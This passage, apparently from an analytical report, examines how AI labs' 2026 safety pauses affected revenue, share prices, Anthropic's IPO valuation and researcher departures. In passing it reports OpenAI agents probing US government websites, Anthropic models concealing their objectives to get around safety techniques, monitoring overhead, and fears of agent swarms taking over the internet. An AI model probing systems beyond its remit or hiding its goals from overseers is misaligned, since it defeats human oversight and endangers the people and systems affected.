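A shortage of computers is a more serious explanation, because a lab that has run out of capacity can't sell more even if demand grows. The halt to Pro sign-ups is unusually direct evidence of a shortage, since OpenAI was turning away people who wanted to pay. But the halt alone was probably too small to stop growth. Adding $5 billion to the run-rate would take about 2.1 million new subscribers at $200 a month, and the cheaper plans and the interface for businesses stayed open. A shortage in mid-September also doesn't prove there was one in November.

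Safety measures may have used up some of that capacity. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitored. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, pointed out that this could force the company to raise prices in the long term. If OpenAI monitors customers' use of a model in the same way, computers that could have handled 120 requests can handle only 100. A training pause frees capacity if the lab can use the idle chips to serve customers.

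Rivals were also releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience considers its first model to match those of the leading labs, though he notes that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through.

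The effects of competition and caution are hard to separate here. A rival's new model attracts customers most easily from a lab that has nothing newer to offer, and in October OpenAI had decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. Google would probably have won some of OpenAI's customers even if that model had been on sale.

The incidents could also have put customers off. Customers still rushed to Astra in September, after July's hack. But on 25 September, just before sales levelled off, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its files might well have waited.

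Revenue figures can't distinguish customers who put off buying because of the incidents from those who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra and bought Gemini instead. Cancellation surveys or a record of what departing customers bought next could show the difference. OpenAI may have both, but it hasn't published either.

### Anthropic's slower summer

Anthropic's growth slowed before OpenAI's did, in the third quarter, when Anthropic had its own pause. But that pause mostly affected models still in development, so its effect on customers would have come too late to explain much of the slowdown. Moving 150 engineers away from products may have mattered more, but customers rarely leave within weeks over a missing feature.

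Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on weaker models, writing that users disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Astra went on sale less than a month before the quarter ended, so it can't explain any slowdown in July or August. Any customers Anthropic lost to Astra in September went to a lab that had just announced its own safety pause.

Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention for Anthropic's Fable model, meaning how long the company keeps records of what customers type. If Anthropic keeps those records to catch misuse, any business it loses over them would result from a safety measure that customers notice whenever they use the product, not from a pause.

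He expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If growth recovers while the company is still calling for a slowdown, that would suggest customers care more about the quality of its models than about its public position.

### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't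 slow down alone.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Some online comments were hostile. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that one user replied to Amodei's post that he hoped Google would crush both companies, and added that he had enjoyed using Neon. Another told Altman that OpenAI's safety measures had gone much too far. People who post angry replies aren't a fair sample of customers, and neither comment shows that anyone cancelled a subscription.

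This delay is a better test than the earlier ones of whether caution loses customers, because there was no incident that could also explain their leaving. It will also take the longest to give a result, because pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Customers won't miss the new Claude until it would otherwise have gone on sale, some time in 2027. How many leave then will depend largely on what Google and OpenAI are selling.

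## How do investors price a lab's caution?

Customers won't feel the effect of Anthropic's latest delay until 2027, but investors can react to news of a delay within minutes, because a share's price depends on what they expect the company to earn later. Their reactions in autumn 2026 show no clear penalty for a single cautious lab. Chipmakers' shares fell sharply in September, when the heads of several labs called for the whole industry to slow down. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public above the price range it had announced. Those shares then rose on the day Anthropic, acting alone, delayed a model, although most AI shares rose that day too.

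### Monday 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Investors had their first chance to react on Monday.

The morning figures below come from Roytburg. The American closing figures come from APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), a market report by Austria's news agency, and from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Asian ones come from 凤凰网 and from 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

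| Company | Business | Morning in New York | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down more than 3% | Down 3.3% |
| AMD | Chips | Down 5–6% | Down 4% |
| Marvell | Chips | Down 5–6% | Down 7.1–9.7% |
| Arm, Applied Materials | Chip designs and chipmaking machines | | Down 7.1–9.7% |
| Micron, Sandisk | Memory | | Down about 5% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | | Down more than 6% |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | | Down about 10% |
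| Zhipu | Chinese AI lab | | Down 9.1% |
| MiniMax | Chinese AI lab | | Down 6.5% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and retail | Down about 1.6% | |
| Alphabet | Advertising, cloud and AI | Up almost 2% | |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | Up 1.6% | |
| Meta | Advertising and AI | Up about 1.4% | |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta | Cybersecurity | | Up 12–14% |

SoftBank fell as much as 13.2% during the day, which probably explains why The News International reports a 13% fall. Alphabet and Meta seem to have kept their gains. The S&P 500's communication services sector, which includes both, closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

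To strip out the wider market's movement, assume that Nvidia usually moves 1.8 times as far as the market (a β of 1.8) and that communication services moves in step with it (a β of 1). Average daily drift (α) is too small to matter over one day. The S&P 500 fell 0.48%, which gives these abnormal returns:

Nvidia: −3.3% − (1.8 × −0.48%) = −2.4%

Communication services: 2.79% − (1 × −0.48%) = +3.3%

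The assumed betas hardly matter because the market moved so little. With a β of 2.5, Nvidia's abnormal return would still be −2.1%. But if Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, which is plausible for such a volatile share, a drop of 2.4% is within its normal range. The falls of 7% or more at Marvell, Arm and Applied Materials are harder to attribute to chance.

### Why chip sellers fell and chip buyers rose

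Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell computing equipment far more than those that buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand if models keep improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from the ones they already have. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which raised its cash flow.

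Suppose a cloud company takes in $200 billion a year in cash from its operations and spends $150 billion of it on data centres, half of that on chips, leaving $50 billion. If it halves its data-centre spending, it has $125 billion left, two and a half times as much, without winning any new customers. Its chip suppliers' sales to it fall from $75 billion to $37.5 billion.

Amazon doesn't fit this account, because its shares fell even though it buys as many chips as anyone. Its stake in Anthropic can't be the reason, since Google's is nearly as large and Alphabet's shares rose. Amazon's shares may have fallen because fuel was getting more expensive that morning, which raises the cost of delivering parcels.

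Wedbush analyst Dan Ives gave a different reason some companies might gain. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, he wrote, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up. He added that China wasn't slowing down. In Luria's account, buyers save money because everyone builds less, while in Ives' account only the leaders slow down and their rivals keep buying chips. The drop in chip shares fits Luria's account better.

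Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming. The labs hadn't announced a moratorium on training, he said, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, didn't expect a drastic slowdown, APA reported, because the leading labs had just started large new infrastructure projects. But he called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, because they already needed data centre building to go very well to meet investors' expectations. The research firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much, arguing that slowing down isn't the same as pausing and that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them.

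Nvidia's modest fall is consistent with this scepticism. If a real slowdown would halve the company's value, an abnormal return of −2.4% implies that investors thought a slowdown about five percentage points more likely than on Friday.

### Oil, interest rates and hackers

Investors had other bad news that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut down an important pipeline, and inflation figures the previous Friday had been high. The yield on 30-year US government debt reached 5.38%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, Xinhua reported. Higher rates hurt AI companies in particular because investors expect most of their profits to come years from now. If the interest rate rises from 5% to 5.25%, a profit due in ten years loses more than 2% of its present value, which is about the size of Nvidia's abnormal return that day.

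Oil prices also complicate the timing. Brent crude was above $108 a barrel in the morning but settled at $105.68. According to APA, falling oil prices helped US shares recover some of their losses, after President Trump said Russia and Ukraine wanted to stop attacking each other's energy facilities. A share that looked resilient at the close may just have benefited from the drop in oil prices.

However, oil and interest rates can't easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft, which buy chips, rose while Nvidia, which sells them, fell. Higher rates would hurt all three. This split is therefore better evidence that the labs' statements mattered than a fall in any one share.

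Investors also learned at the same time that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and that he feared a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The 12–14% gains at cybersecurity companies were the largest moves in the table. They make sense only as a response to the danger, because a company that sells protection against hackers gains nothing from slower AI progress.

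A third possible cause of SoftBank's loss is that Altman had just said OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, would have to wait longer to sell any of its stake at a public price. Its shares had already fallen in June on reports of a delay (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SoftBank also owns most of Arm, one of the chip companies whose shares fell furthest on 14 September.

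### Why the day doesn't measure a penalty on one lab

At most, share prices on 14 September show how investors thought a general slowdown would affect the companies around the labs. Amodei had asked everyone to slow down and two of his main competitors had agreed, so no lab was acting alone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded.

Chipmakers' shares fell sharply. They should barely have moved if investors had expected one lab's customers to switch to its rivals. Shares in the Chinese labs also fell, although those labs hadn't promised to slow down and should have been well placed to take business from American labs that had. Zhipu's fall is weak evidence because the company had announced a $5 billion fundraising the day before, and issuing new shares usually lowers the price of existing ones. Caixin reported no such reason for MiniMax's fall, but MiniMax may have fallen simply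 because technology shares fell across Asia.

A general slowdown might benefit a cautious lab, since the lab wouldn't lose customers to faster competitors. Anthropic's shares would have been the best evidence, but they began trading two months too late.

### What prices did next

The sell-off was short. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell another 0.52%, slightly more than on Monday, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the drop to expectations of a rate rise. By about 23 September, three days into OpenAI's second training pause, the index stood near 7,713, 0.7% higher than on the Friday before Amodei's essay.

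The big chip buyers' shares had also stopped moving together. On 23 September, Alphabet fell 4%, Microsoft was flat and Meta rose (Moadel, 2026, *Alphabet Drops 4%, Meta Edges Higher as AI Rotation Splits Big Tech*). If investors had still been betting on the savings from a slowdown, all three should have gained. But the recovery of the whole index doesn't show that chipmakers recovered, because other companies' gains could have offset their losses.

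AI shares fell much further in November. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% in the week of the midterm elections, about ten times its loss on 14 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, attributed the fall to fears that the victorious Democrats would regulate AI more strictly and scrutinize data centres. A board investigation at Nvidia then added to investors' worries. On the afternoon of 30 November, the S&P 500 was at 7,350, which was 3.5% below its close on 14 September. Traders again expected a rate rise.

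Strict regulation would force every lab to be careful, so the November losses may partly reflect what investors expect caution to cost. But regulation could also raise costs or block data centres without making any model safer, and no lab could avoid the loss by being less cautious than its competitors.

### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

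Some of the risks Anthropic lists are very unusual for a share sale. It says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how safe they are. It also warns that the entire insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

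The political risks include possible nationalization as well as the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic expects the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. It also warns that customers could delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protections in their contracts. Those protections would cost Anthropic money without showing up in any count of lost customers.

Nolan considered these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before a listing. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings are fair, because a sentence about human extinction is startling in a prospectus but doesn't commit the company to giving up any revenue.

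According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company, but would carry out the rest of its plan for slower development only if the whole industry joined in. Its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The company therefore expects falling behind to be very expensive. But Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns that using AI this way could be "a considerable safety risk" if progress speeds up sharply.

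### What risk disclosures can and can't show

US law allows investors to sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, but they have a weak case if the company warned them. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that could go wrong. The warning about the Pentagon shows that Anthropic's lawyers could imagine customers leaving over it, but it isn't evidence that many have left or will.

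Readers can't tell much about how likely a danger is from the number of pages a company writes about it. A company that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could print the same paragraph as a company that put it at one in five.

Specific statements that a company adds later are more informative. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which it defines as roughly doubling the pace. It said that no current model had crossed the threshold, but that it was considering policy changes to keep humans in control of development. The amendment included a threshold and a forecast of when the company might reach it, which an all-purpose legal warning wouldn't need.

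The prospectus was a poor guide to whether Anthropic would slow down alone. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced it would delay training its next model, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 November that it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. News outlets gave very different valuations of the company at that price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) compared its $1.02 trillion figure with the $1.2–1.3 trillion that investors had discussed, according to an earlier Bloomberg report. Nolan gave a value of up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some outlets had reported in September.

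Most of this confusion comes from counting shares differently. A value of $1.02 trillion at $78 a share implies about 13 billion shares. The $1.4 trillion is "fully diluted", which means that it also counts shares the company would have to issue under options and similar promises, and it implies about 18 billion. Applying both counts to the later prices gives:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
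|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, top of planned range | $78 | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Final offer price | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 30 November, afternoon | $102 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

These values roughly match the $1.3 trillion first-day close reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). They also explain how *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) could report a value above $2 trillion that morning. Private investors usually count shares on a fully diluted basis, so the offer price probably valued the company well above the $965 billion of May.

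It is unclear whether Amodei's call for a slowdown lowered the price. The $2 trillion figure was still circulating on 17 September, five days after his essay, so the essay alone hadn't ended hopes of it. By the time Anthropic set its range, it had reported slower growth in the third quarter and AI shares had slumped after the midterms. Either could explain a lower target.

The final price is harder to reconcile with a heavy penalty. Anthropic charged $83 a share, 6% above the top of its range, and sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million. CBS News reported that it raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June. Investors bought those shares after Anthropic had called for a slowdown and warned them about human extinction. But the price is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies and their banks often start with a low range so that they can raise it later.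 The price may also reflect revenue growth, since Anthropic had just reported that its run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion in October.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even though the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). But people who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were down 13% by the close. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that the investment bank Needham expected the shares to reach $150, but within a week or so they were trading below $83.

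### The first share price for one lab's delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. It was the first lab with its own traded shares to choose to slow down alone, and its shares were up 11% at $102 that afternoon, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026).

Most of that rise was probably unrelated to the delay. AI shares were recovering from the November sell-off for a second day. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, rose almost 9% and almost 8%, and an index of chipmakers gained 3.6%. Anthropic rose only about two percentage points more than CoreWeave. Anthropic's shares had also climbed by more than a fifth from their low the week before, so a two-point gap is well within their normal variation.

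Still, a large penalty would be hard to miss. If the delay had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, its shares would otherwise have gained about 23%, far more than the rest of the sector did. A penalty of 2% or 3% could easily have gone unnoticed.

Rivals' share prices are also inconclusive. Alphabet's shares rose sharply that day, as they would if investors expected Anthropic's customers to move to Gemini. But Alphabet also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and an 11% rise in Anthropic's shares added about $18 billion to the value of that stake.

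### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has no share price, so the closest equivalents are its listing plans and the valuations it asks private investors to accept. In an interview on Friday 11 September, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of the events around AI safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). If that was the real reason, OpenAI delayed raising money from public investors partly out of caution.

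But OpenAI had been considering delaying its IPO for months, for commercial reasons. In June Bloomberg attributed the possible delay to recent volatility in technology shares, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). According to another report that month, Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, and OpenAI's losses were growing.

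Altman cited safety to explain the delay in OpenAI's listing three weeks after Friar had made 2027 the likely date. Garfinkle wondered whether AI companies find it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. Safety may have ruled out a surprise listing in late 2026, but it can't explain a delay that OpenAI was already planning.

OpenAI's private fundraising went worse than it had hoped. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Yet less than two weeks earlier, Altman had told the news site Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, Stan reported.

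The 11% cut in OpenAI's valuation came after it had paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cut could include a penalty for caution. However, the S&P 500 fell about 5% between late September and the end of November. If OpenAI's value tends to move twice as far as the market, that fall would explain most of the cut, and flat revenue would be enough to explain the rest. The deal wasn't finished on 1 December, so even $1.25 trillion was only what OpenAI hoped to get.

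### Do investors pay less because of a lab's governance?

Nobody has published a measurement of any discount investors apply for Anthropic's governance. Anthropic tells investors on the front page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) about its duties as a public benefit corporation, and that its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If investors pay less as a result, the discount could be for the safety mission or for the founders' control, which many technology companies have without such a mission.

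Google, Nvidia and five other business partners agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price the public paid for voting ones. The equal price is only weak evidence that they placed no value on voting rights in general, because an ordinary shareholder's vote is worth very little at Anthropic and these partners also had business reasons to stay close to the company.

Comparing Anthropic's valuation with OpenAI's gives a rough check. At the offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 18 times its run-rate revenue. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is also about 18 times its revenue, if its partners' sales are counted in full, as they are in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic was growing faster, so investors should have been willing to pay a higher multiple for it, and the equal multiples could be a sign of a discount. By 30 November, though, Anthropic's multiple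 had risen to more than 22.

OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because it has a nonprofit foundation and made safety promises of its own. If investors discount both companies for limiting their profits, the gap between their valuations will understate that discount.

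## Do researchers leave after safety disputes, and where do they go?

Several of OpenAI's most senior researchers left over safety disputes between 2020 and 2024, and most of the well-known ones joined or founded companies that promised more caution. The best-known people to resign over safety in 2026 left Anthropic, and they didn't go to a rival. Among the thousands of researchers who change jobs without publicity, Anthropic has been better than other labs at attracting and keeping people. Its reputation for caution probably helps, but the rising value of its shares could explain much of this.

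### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in December 2020 (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). They founded Anthropic the next year with five other former OpenAI employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that several former employees said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also cited personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Altman.

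The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may be the most expensive staff loss any lab has had, because their company overtook OpenAI on revenue in 2026. But if they had stayed, Google or another startup might have won many of the same customers, so Anthropic's sales shouldn't all be counted as OpenAI's loss.

The founders moved to a more cautious lab, but that lab was also a new competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually raises the risk of disaster.

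### OpenAI's losses in 2024

After the board crisis of November 2023, Hetzner reported warnings of a brain drain at OpenAI. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, thought its staff might have to choose between the company's commercial side and its original mission. Almost all of them had just threatened to quit in support of Altman. The prominent people who left six months later were on the other side of that argument.

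Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike ran OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever made no such complaint in public. In June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superhuman AI. By September the company had raised $1 billion from investors.

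John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's work, moved to Anthropic in August. He wanted to focus on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, but said OpenAI had supported such research. He left Anthropic about six months later for another startup.

| Who left, and when | Stated reason | Destination | Was it more cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|
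| The Amodeis and five others, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Leaders didn't take safety seriously enough | Founded Anthropic | Yes |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | No public complaint about safety | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Yes, by its own account |
| John Schulman, OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment | Anthropic | Yes |
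| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Said he would study poetry | No new lab |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing and gambling with lives | Left the industry | No new lab |

### What happens to the lab they leave

A safety dispute can make a lab less cautious by driving out the people most likely to object to risks. Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical lab, has 200 researchers, and 40 of them would refuse to skip a safety test. If 30 of those 40 resign after a dispute and join its rival Harrow, only 10 of the remaining 170 (6%, down from 20%) would refuse the next time managers want to skip a test.

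Harrow becomes more cautious when the 30 objectors join it, so the total effect depends on which lab ends up ahead. If Oxbow builds the most powerful model, the objectors won't be there to influence it. If they leave the industry instead of joining Harrow, neither lab will have them on staff.

OpenAI lost the heads of its long-term safety team and then closed the team, but these departures didn't make the company permanently unwilling to slow down. Two years later, it paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, serious incidents had given the remaining staff strong reasons for caution.

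People can also change fields without changing their views on safety. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI, then left in late 2024 and co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she quit the startup, citing exhaustion, and two days later news broke that she was returning to OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Many safety researchers fear this work most, which may be why she took it on.

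### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Mills (2026) notes in *Scoop* that researchers at other companies, particularly Google, have also resigned over safety.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined for its safety reputation. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

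Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had already moved to the lab with the best reputation for safety and concluded that it was in the same race, so a more cautious employer wouldn't have solved his problem. On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

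Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, which makes his stated reason more believable. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic lost business, but he had accused OpenAI of the same thing.

Others agreed with Coxon but stayed at their companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI, though he considered the risk from current models low. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that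 he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown that Saturday. 凤凰网 describes it as a response to the uproar over Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. If that is right, one researcher who had been there four months did more to change Anthropic's public position by leaving than he could have by staying. Counting departures would then miss some of the effect a resignation has on a lab.

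### How many people stay, and who gains the rest

The most widely cited figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses public LinkedIn profiles to track careers. It calculated the share of each company's employees who were still there two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

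The Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. That group was small, since Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, The Information reported. If the group had about 100 people, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is two people and its lead over OpenAI is 13. The OpenAI gap is probably real, and the two-year period for many OpenAI employees included the board crisis or the departures of May 2024. But SignalFire didn't publish separate rates for before and after those events, so its data can't show whether they caused anyone to leave.

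SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect company size, because a bigger company has more people who could leave. OpenAI had about 4.4 times as many employees as Anthropic at the start of 2023 and about 2.6 times as many at the end. Adjusting for size would reduce the OpenAI ratio to roughly two or three.

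SignalFire invests in AI startups and uses its data to advertise its help with hiring. That gives it a reason to publish striking rankings, though not an obvious reason to favour Anthropic. The rankings also depend on the measure used. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), published three months later, Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon led in keeping engineers. The firm's next annual report (SignalFire, 2026) gave no new retention rates for individual labs.

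The newest data come from Zeki Data, a British company. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

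These ratios flatter companies that are growing fast, because hiring more people raises the ratio even if nobody decides to stay longer. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. For every 100 people at the start of a year, those rates and ratios imply:

Anthropic: 159 hired, 7 left

OpenAI: 118 hired, 21 left

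People left Anthropic at about a third of OpenAI's rate. This estimate combines average growth since 2022 with hiring ratios for 2025, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. The comparison still favours Anthropic, because much of its staff had only just arrived and few people quit just before their first shares vest.

The 2025 ratios can't show how staff reacted to the conflicts of 2026. The evidence from that year is mostly about famous recruits. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February evidently didn't deter them. But another leading DeepMind researcher, Noam Shazeer, left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure.

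### Does a reputation for caution make hiring cheaper?

If researchers value working for a careful lab, some should accept its offers over better-paid ones, and fewer should leave when a competitor offers them a raise. That would offset part of what the lab loses by being cautious.

*What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which SignalFire wrote with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, credits the company's mission above all for how many people accept its job offers. In 2025, 88% of people offered technical jobs there accepted, as did 95% of those offered jobs in sales and related work. These numbers don't clearly support that explanation. Researchers are the people most likely to care about AI safety, yet they turned Anthropic down more often than salespeople did, probably because they had better offers elsewhere. Anthropic also interviews every candidate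 about its values and rejects strong ones who don't share them. People who would have turned down a job over the mission may therefore never get an offer, which would push up the acceptance rate.

Whether researchers turn down higher pay is a better test. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made very large offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He also claimed that his employees were staying anyway. If so, some of them turned down a lot of money.

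Anthropic's engineers weren't poorly paid, though. In August 2026, the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Showing that caution saves Anthropic money on pay would require comparing its offers with those that OpenAI and Google made to the same people.

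Amodei has worried that more new employees are joining for the money. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that he answered honestly that he wouldn't be happy. 凤凰网 repeats a story about another who deleted all his posts in favour of open-source software, rehearsed the argument that it was a security risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year. That story is second-hand, but a well-known interview question about values is easy to prepare for, and some applicants pay more than $4,000 for coaching.

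When a lab slows down, employees who joined for the shares may leave, or stay and argue against caution. Even a lab that attracted its staff with its principles may find it harder to act on them once it has made those staff rich.

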